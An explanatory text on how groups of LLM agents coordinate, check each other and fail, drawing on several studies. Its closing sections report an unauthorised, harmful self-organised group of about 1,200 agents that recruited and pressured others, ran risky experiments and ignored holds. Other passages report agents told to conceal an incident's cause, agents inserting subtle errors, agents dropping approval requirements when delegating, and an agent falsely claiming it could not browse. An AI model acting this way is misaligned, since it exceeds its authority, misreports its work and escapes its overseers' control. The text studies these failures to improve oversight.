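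**Who checks.** A separate checker is useful only if it catches mistakes the producer misses, so a test that runs as ordinary code is often the best choice. *Agentifying Agentic AI* suggests building the group around conventional programs that hold the goal and check the result, with language models handling the practical details. The check should come before other agents use the result. Otherwise they may build on a mistake for many steps, which someone then has to find and undo. The checker also needs the authority to withhold a result, which the data specialist in the copper example lacked.

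**Who may stop the work.** If every member can stop the whole group, false alarms will often stop it. With ten agents, each independently raising a false alarm on 2% of days, the group stops on 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of days. If only the coordinator can stop the group, nobody can stop it when the coordinator is at fault. It is better to let any member pause its own part and whatever depends on it, and have a named person decide whether to end the project. An order to stop can also get lost. Where continuing could do serious harm, the agents' permission to work should expire unless someone renews it, so that the work stops if a message is lost.

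### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now let three agents attempt each step independently and take the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of them make the same mistake. If any two wrong answers count as the same mistake, which is the worst case, the probability of this is

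3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

If half of the errors are common to all three agents, voting cannot remove that half. Each step then goes wrong about 0.5% of the time through shared errors and about 0.008% of the time through independent ones, which gives

0.9949¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

Even an unlimited number of voters could not raise this above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The differences grow with the length of the task.

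| Steps | One attempt | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 0.6% |

A checker can do better than a vote when the voters make many of the same errors. If a test catches nine in ten mistakes and the agent repairs them before moving on, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. These calculations also assume that any mistake ruins the whole task. In the flood report, a wrong date for one school would be embarrassing but would leave the other thirty-nine entries intact.

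### A million steps without a mistake

A striking demonstration of voting over a long task uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which the best reasoning models of the time usually managed five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

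Their system completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. It made each move as follows:

1. A program gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
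3. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning position on to the next agent, which was a new call to the same model.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and the rest of the time the model always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3 votes, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so the whole puzzle has about a 99.9% chance of success. With p = 0.99, a lead of three would give only about a 34% chance, but a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

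Small steps are essential to this method. If each agent had to make m moves before a vote, two agents would agree only if they got the whole sequence right or made exactly the same mistake. The computation needed per move for a usable vote would then grow in proportion to 1 / pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting a single move right. If p were 99%, voting after every 100 moves would take about 2.7 times as much computation per move as voting after each one, and voting after every 1,000 would take about 23,000 times as much.

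Shared errors were rare. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs of the model never made an error on the same position. Over the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors. If a wrong move had been the model's most likely answer at even one position, more votes would have confirmed the mistake.

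Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Every agent received a correct strategy, so none had to plan. The steps were known in advance and nearly uniform, so the researchers could estimate the error rate and choose the lead before the full run. A few lines of text contained everything the next agent needed, and nothing changed on the pegs between moves. Answers were exact, so a program could count votes by comparing them. The flood report has hardly any of these features. The second worker discovered the insurer's new numbering only during the work, and two good descriptions of the same flood may not share a sentence.

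A single agent could follow the same procedure by saving the position to a file, clearing its context after each move and answering each request several times. There is therefore no group gain over a matched baseline, although Meyerson and colleagues present the result as an advantage of many agents over one. An agent allowed to write code could solve the puzzle with a few lines, but Meyerson and colleagues deliberately excluded tools to test how reliably models carry out many steps.

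The experiment is better evidence for the design principle of dividing work into steps small enough to check and correcting each one before the next begins. Applying this principle to less orderly tasks requires agents that can find the steps themselves. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising but consider it an open question which important tasks agents can break down this far.

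## Checking whether distributed groups last

A distributed group has no coordinator to notice when a member stops working or the task changes. Unless the members share this duty, nobody reassigns the work, so an assessor has to follow the group for some time to find out whether it lasts.

### What to watch

Take the flood group without its coordinator: two workers and a checker that share a file about forty schools. If the education office wants a new report every month, the assessor should record four things:

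- **Agreement.** How often do the agents settle a disputed entry by the deadline, and how often is the settled entry right?
- **Division of effort.** What does each agent add to the result? Counting messages is a poor measure, since a busy agent may only repeat what others have found. It is better to rerun an old report without one of the agents and see how much worse it gets.
- **Recovery.** If an agent stops or starts to deliver faulty work, how long do the others take to notice, and how long does the report take to return to its earlier standard?
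- **Goal.** Is the group still doing what the office asked? The assessor can put a minor instruction in the original brief, such as leaving out pupils' names, and check whether the tenth report still follows it.

A single agent with the same total budget as the group should also write some of the monthly reports. If its reports and the group's get worse in the same month, the task has probably become harder.

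These checks can begin before the group does any real work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing the group to do things that could cause harm. They warn that a group of safe agents can still be unsafe, because some failures arise only when agents interact.

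### Deciding together on partial information

Members of a distributed group each know something the others don't, so they have to pool their knowledge to decide well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested how well language models do this on 180 tasks of three kinds. In the simplest kind, two agents choose a menu, and each knows some of the ingredients in stock and some of the guests' preferences, which are given as numbers. In a harder kind, the preferences are given as incomplete descriptions in ordinary language. In the third kind, three agents divide jobs among themselves, and each knows only its own resources and some of the shared ones.

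The agents can talk for up to six rounds, and all receive the same reward. The two menu planners have an equal say, while the group of three has a leader that makes the final decision. The score is the reward as a percentage of the highest possible reward. A plan that breaks a limit, for example by using more rice than there is, scores zero. The table compares each group with one copy of the same model that had all the information from the start. No agent had a calculator or other tools.

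| Model | Menu from numbers: group / one agent | Menu from descriptions: group / one agent | Dividing jobs: group / one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

The groups usually scored lower than the single agent. The GPT-5.1 pairs, for example, scored 56 when they had to work from descriptions, because they produced a valid menu in only 60% of the tasks. Their valid menus scored about 93 on average, slightly more than the single agent's menus. The tasks they completed may have been the easier ones, but the pairs' main problem was clearly that they often failed to reach a usable decision.

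For the job-division tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried groups in which every member had all the information. This lets us split the difference between the group and the single agent into two parts:

group − one agent = benefit of discussion − cost of scattered information

For GPT-5.1, discussion added 3.9 points and scattered information subtracted 15.3, leaving the group 11.4 points behind. For GLM-4.7, discussion added 21.0 and scattered information subtracted 19.4, leaving the group 1.6 points ahead. GPT-4.1 mini gained 14.5 points from discussion and lost only 5.3 to scattered information. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of discussion to the chance to reflect and correct mistakes. However, the single agent had only one round to decide, so some of the benefit may come from extra computing.

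These tasks also give a mild test of whether agents can share limited resources. Without tools, the GPT-5.1 groups found a valid division of jobs in 98% of the tasks, the GLM-4.7 groups in 73% and the DeepSeek groups in 62%. Groups that overdrew a resource had probably miscalculated, since no agent could gain by taking more than its share. A tool that computes the best plan raised the DeepSeek groups to 90%. It did not help the GPT-5.1 groups, whose agents never adopted the tool's final plan exactly. That plan would have scored 96.7 on average, compared with 76.1 for the agents' own plans.

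Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 with their internal reasoning switched off and used one fixed agent design. Current models might do much better. But the tasks took at most six rounds and nothing changed during them, so they were easier than a project that lasts for months.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Members can also agree too readily. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes examples from groups that estimated probabilities for forecasting questions. In one group, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are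 single cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

A much larger study found the same lack of checking in current models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own files and could reach the others only by message. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

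One agent, for example, reported that it couldn't access the web because its browser was disabled, although it could have fetched pages another way. When the others accept a report like this, nobody tries again. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the system's rules force a check. In the flood group, the shared file could reject any entry that doesn't name a document, and the checker could open a random tenth of the documents each month.

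### Members that do less than their share

Free riding means enjoying what a group produces without doing one's part. Suppose each of five agents can spend 1 unit of its budget to produce 3 units of benefit, which all five share equally. An agent gets back only 0.6 units from its own contribution, so it saves 0.4 units by contributing nothing. But if all five contribute, each ends up 2 units better off than if none do.

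Agents have no reason to free ride when they all work for the same reward. They may have one when they belong to different companies, or when a single company scores each of them separately. Reid and colleagues therefore list mixed motives among the risks even when a single organisation controls every agent.

A total score can hide this. In some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, one agent had private instructions to cover up the cause of a security incident, while another held the only evidence. A final report that hid the cause could sometimes still pass the checks. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each agent separately, by how well it served the person or organisation it worked for.

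Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a different kind of free riding, in which a supplier promises an agent with a strong model but secretly uses a cheaper one. They tested seven frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents) by building groups with GPT-4o and then replacing the model behind one role with a weaker Llama model.

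The damage depended mostly on which role got the weaker model. In programming tasks, replacing the model that wrote the code lowered the results of three frameworks by 20%, 78% and 79%, while replacing the model in any other role made no difference. The damage also depended on how weak the replacement was. In the more fragile frameworks, switching to Llama 3.1 70B usually lowered results by less than 10%, but switching to the much older and smaller Llama 2 7B could lower them by more than 60%. In one debate system, results improved when weaker models took over the debaters' roles but not the moderator's.

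In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues instructed one agent to put subtle errors in its answers. Programming performance fell by 30 to 45% in most frameworks, by 79% in the debate system and by 91% in the worst case. A member that produces plausible but wrong work can therefore do more harm than one that contributes little.

The study is weaker evidence about distributed groups than its title suggests. The agents ran on different companies' machines, but a central server managed them all. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Still, its method of replacing each member's model in turn with a weaker one is useful for any group, because the drop in results shows which members the group depends on. If the results don't change, the group may not need that member.

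### Losing and gaining members

Zhang and colleagues also disconnected agents during a task. In most of these tests, groups built with the Camel framework completed no tasks, because the software had no procedure for a missing agent. Groups built with two other frameworks, which kept trying to reconnect, completed part of the work. They completed every task when the researchers allowed enough reconnection attempts to outlast the interruption.

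So ordinary code can handle a short interruption. But when a member leaves for good, repeated attempts to reach it waste time, and someone else has to take over its work. In the flood group, another worker can take over a school once the first worker's claim on it expires. The assessor should test this by stopping a worker without warning halfway through its work on a school, and should repeat the test because the first success may depend on which school it was.

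New members can also cause problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran 83 scenarios in which specialist agents joined a company's data team over time. The new agents often disrupted a division of work that had worked before, and in some teams the agents kept sending each other questions and never submitted a result. Larger teams were also more likely to submit their work before hearing back from every agent they had asked.

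Part of the difficulty is that agents often don't look for help. The agents in these runs had a directory of the others and what they could do, but they mostly contacted another agent only when the task named a document that agent held. In some final reports, agents stated that nobody had provided a file, although an agent in the directory had it and nobody had asked for it. A distributed group relies on its members to discover who holds what by themselves, so this finding is a strong reason to give current agents explicit instructions about it.

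### Common failures and drifting goals

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of LLM groups in general. They closely analysed 150 traces, which are complete records of a group's run, and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then published more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks with the failures marked.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an earlier set of about 200 traces, about 42% of failures came from the way people had specified the task or the system, 37% from agents that misunderstood or worked against each other, and 21% from poor checking of the result. A single agent can also fail because of a bad specification, so the 37% is the best indication of how much trouble comes from acting together. These percentages are shares of the failures that occurred and do not measure how often a group fails.

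Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison of such groups to organisations of capable people that fail because their structure is flawed. The newer results partly support this argument. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far more capable than the models of early 2025, but they still didn't check one another's claims. It is hard to say whether they make fewer mistakes of the other kinds, because the two studies used different tasks and categories.

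Goals can drift when agents pass work on. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents frequently changed the conditions attached to a task when they delegated it, for example by dropping a price ceiling or no longer requiring someone's approval before an action. Such changes accumulate over many handovers. A long-lived group should therefore keep its original instructions in a file that no agent can change, and every agent should read them there instead of relying on another agent's summary.

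Sometimes the group should change its goal, for example because the office has decided to include nurseries. The records must then show who authorised the change. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that final results often did not link an action to the instruction that allowed it.

### How large a group can stay in agreement

Most of the evidence so far comes from small groups. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that the largest group that can reach agreement grows quickly with the ability of the model, so larger groups may not do worse.

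The agents had to agree on one of two meaningless options, k and z. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw which option each of the others currently supported and then chose again. Agents made about ten choices each, on average, in a round of decisions. If everyone then agreed, the group stayed together, and otherwise it split into supporters of k and supporters of z. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B kept splitting, but one of the resulting groups, with 25 members, soon reached full agreement.

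The behaviour of nearly all the models fits one formula. If m is the share of agents for k minus the share for z, then an agent chooses k with probability

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. When 60% of the agents support k, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent then chooses k about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 2 it chooses k 69% of the time, and the majority does grow.

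A growing majority may still stop short of full agreement. With β = 1.5, a large group settles at about 93% for one option, and the remaining 7% keep changing. A short calculation shows what full agreement requires:

1. Once everyone supports k, an agent still chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β).
2. If each of the N agents chooses once, about N × e^(−2β) of them will defect.
3. This number is below 1 when β is greater than ½ ln N.

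De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the theory of magnets, in which atoms line up with their neighbours much as these agents do. The threshold rises slowly with group size, from about 1.7 for a group of 30 to about 3.5 for a group of 1,000. But with most models β falls as the group grows, and beyond a certain size the group takes impractically long to agree.

That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. For comparison, De Marzo and colleagues put the limit for informal groups of people at about 200. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o came out a month after the GPT-4 Turbo version in the study, yet its critical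 size was less than a tenth as large.

All these models are old. The largest groups were tested least: the average for GPT-4 Turbo is based on three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. The experiment also made agreement unusually easy. Every agent could see what all the others had chosen, neither option was better, and the agents had no work to do afterwards. When De Marzo and colleagues called the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", so a group may agree simply because its members share a bias.

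The experiment is therefore evidence that large groups can settle on an arbitrary rule, such as which of two file formats to use, but not that a thousand agents could write a report together. Groups also counted as stable once they had agreed in two successive rounds of decisions, which is a much weaker test of whether a group lasts than producing ten monthly reports.

### Conventions that form without a leader

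Agents can also develop a common practice without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had language models play the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people. Agents meet in pairs, and each tries to choose the same name for something as its partner, using its memory of past encounters to guess what the partner will say. The models developed shared conventions through these paired encounters.

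The group sometimes preferred certain names even when its members, tested alone, had no preference. An assessor who examined only individual agents would miss this bias. A small minority of agents who always used a different name could also eventually get the whole group to abandon its convention and switch to theirs.

The size of this minority is hard to predict. Controlled experiments with people suggest a tipping point of about 25%, but observations outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 40% for some conventions in company leadership. In a group of 200 agents, the minority could be anywhere from one agent to 80. A developer who needs a convention to last should find the number by adding stubborn agents to a test group, a few at a time.

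Critics objected that the models might only be repeating material about the naming game from their training data. They also considered part of the result trivial, because the game has a rule that discards alternative names after a successful match. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this rule is a standard part of the game. The study aimed to see how groups of models behave in an established experiment, not whether conventions arise under any conditions. The reply also points to the collective bias and the tipping points, which this rule alone does not explain. But the critics have a point about the scope of the result, because an agent that follows a naming convention in a game may still abandon a division of labour when its own part becomes difficult.

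### An unplanned group of 1,200 agents

The largest known group of this kind formed by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately on a test. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 took part in one joint effort. The activity was unauthorised and harmful.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the group was organised. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI.

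One agent started a message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. About ten hours later a new agent arrived, and the founder gave it a file with everything it had learned. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the founder was running low on computing budget and its successor had more. The successor divided the work into several lines of research and assigned agents to them, and many of them delegated parts to others. Some agents had special roles, such as recruiting volunteers or owning a shared resource.

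The group also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from changing something, or VETO to block a proposal. Personal mailboxes began much as conventions do in the naming game. The first agent to set one up received no messages in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main board had become too crowded. It told the others how to use its mailbox, and they began writing to it. More agents set up their own later that day.

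In one case the group recovered well from a missing member. An agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent and let the other agent keep the task. The rules did not always work so well. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and some agents ignored a HOLD and overwrote one another's work.

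Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and when one found that its part had become impossible, it told the others, as a joint persistent goal would require. Some gave up their own runs in experiments that could only help the other agents. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

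These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers believed they could no longer succeed, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. The agents also had much the same problem to solve. In a sample of 100 that joined the large joint effort, 97 showed interest in the same information, while only 21 mentioned helping others or strengthening the group. Cooperation may be much harder to sustain among agents that want different things.

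About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, which probably made it easier for them to understand each other. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine this training, so we can't tell how much of the organisation the agents had learned beforehand.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the group was coordinated. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5% of the group, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

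They believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This is an informed judgement, but nobody tested it by giving a single agent the budget of 1,200 agents.

### Whether the group was really distributed

Axios describes the group as a "sprawling hierarchy", and some evidence supports this. While the founder's successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly selected agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that came from the successor, directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%.

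But 90% of the assignments came from other agents, and the successor was not one of the main coordinators of the large joint effort. Two of the coordinators had taken on that role during the work. Most members joined on their own initiative after reading the board, and only 25 of the 100 in the sample gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason. No single agent planned everything, directed everyone or held all the information. If the investigators are right about what the group could do, it therefore fits the definition of distributed joint agency. However, it was less distributed than a group of equals, because a few agents had far more influence than the rest and nearly all communication depended on one message board.

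We can't tell from the group's decline how much it needed its coordinators. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. They included every central coordinator the investigators had identified. Activity then fell sharply, which could be because the group had lost its coordinators, because it had also lost many ordinary members, or because it had found little of what it was looking for.

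Some of the group's practices continued after these agents were gone. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages the earlier ones had introduced to prevent impersonation. The investigation did not cover this period, so it is unclear whether the later agents also adopted the earlier goals. A written record can preserve a group's methods after its members are gone, which is useful when the group is doing what people want but dangerous otherwise.

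A developer could separate the effect of losing coordinators from that of losing other members by testing an authorised group in a closed environment. The developer would stop the five agents that hand out the most assignments in one set of runs, stop five others chosen at random in a second, and leave the group undisturbed in a third. If the group recovers equally well in the first two sets, its organisation doesn't depend on particular agents. If it recovers only from the random losses, it has coordinators in practice, even if it was designed without them. The developer should repeat the test after a few weeks, because a group that starts out as equals may have acquired coordinators by then.
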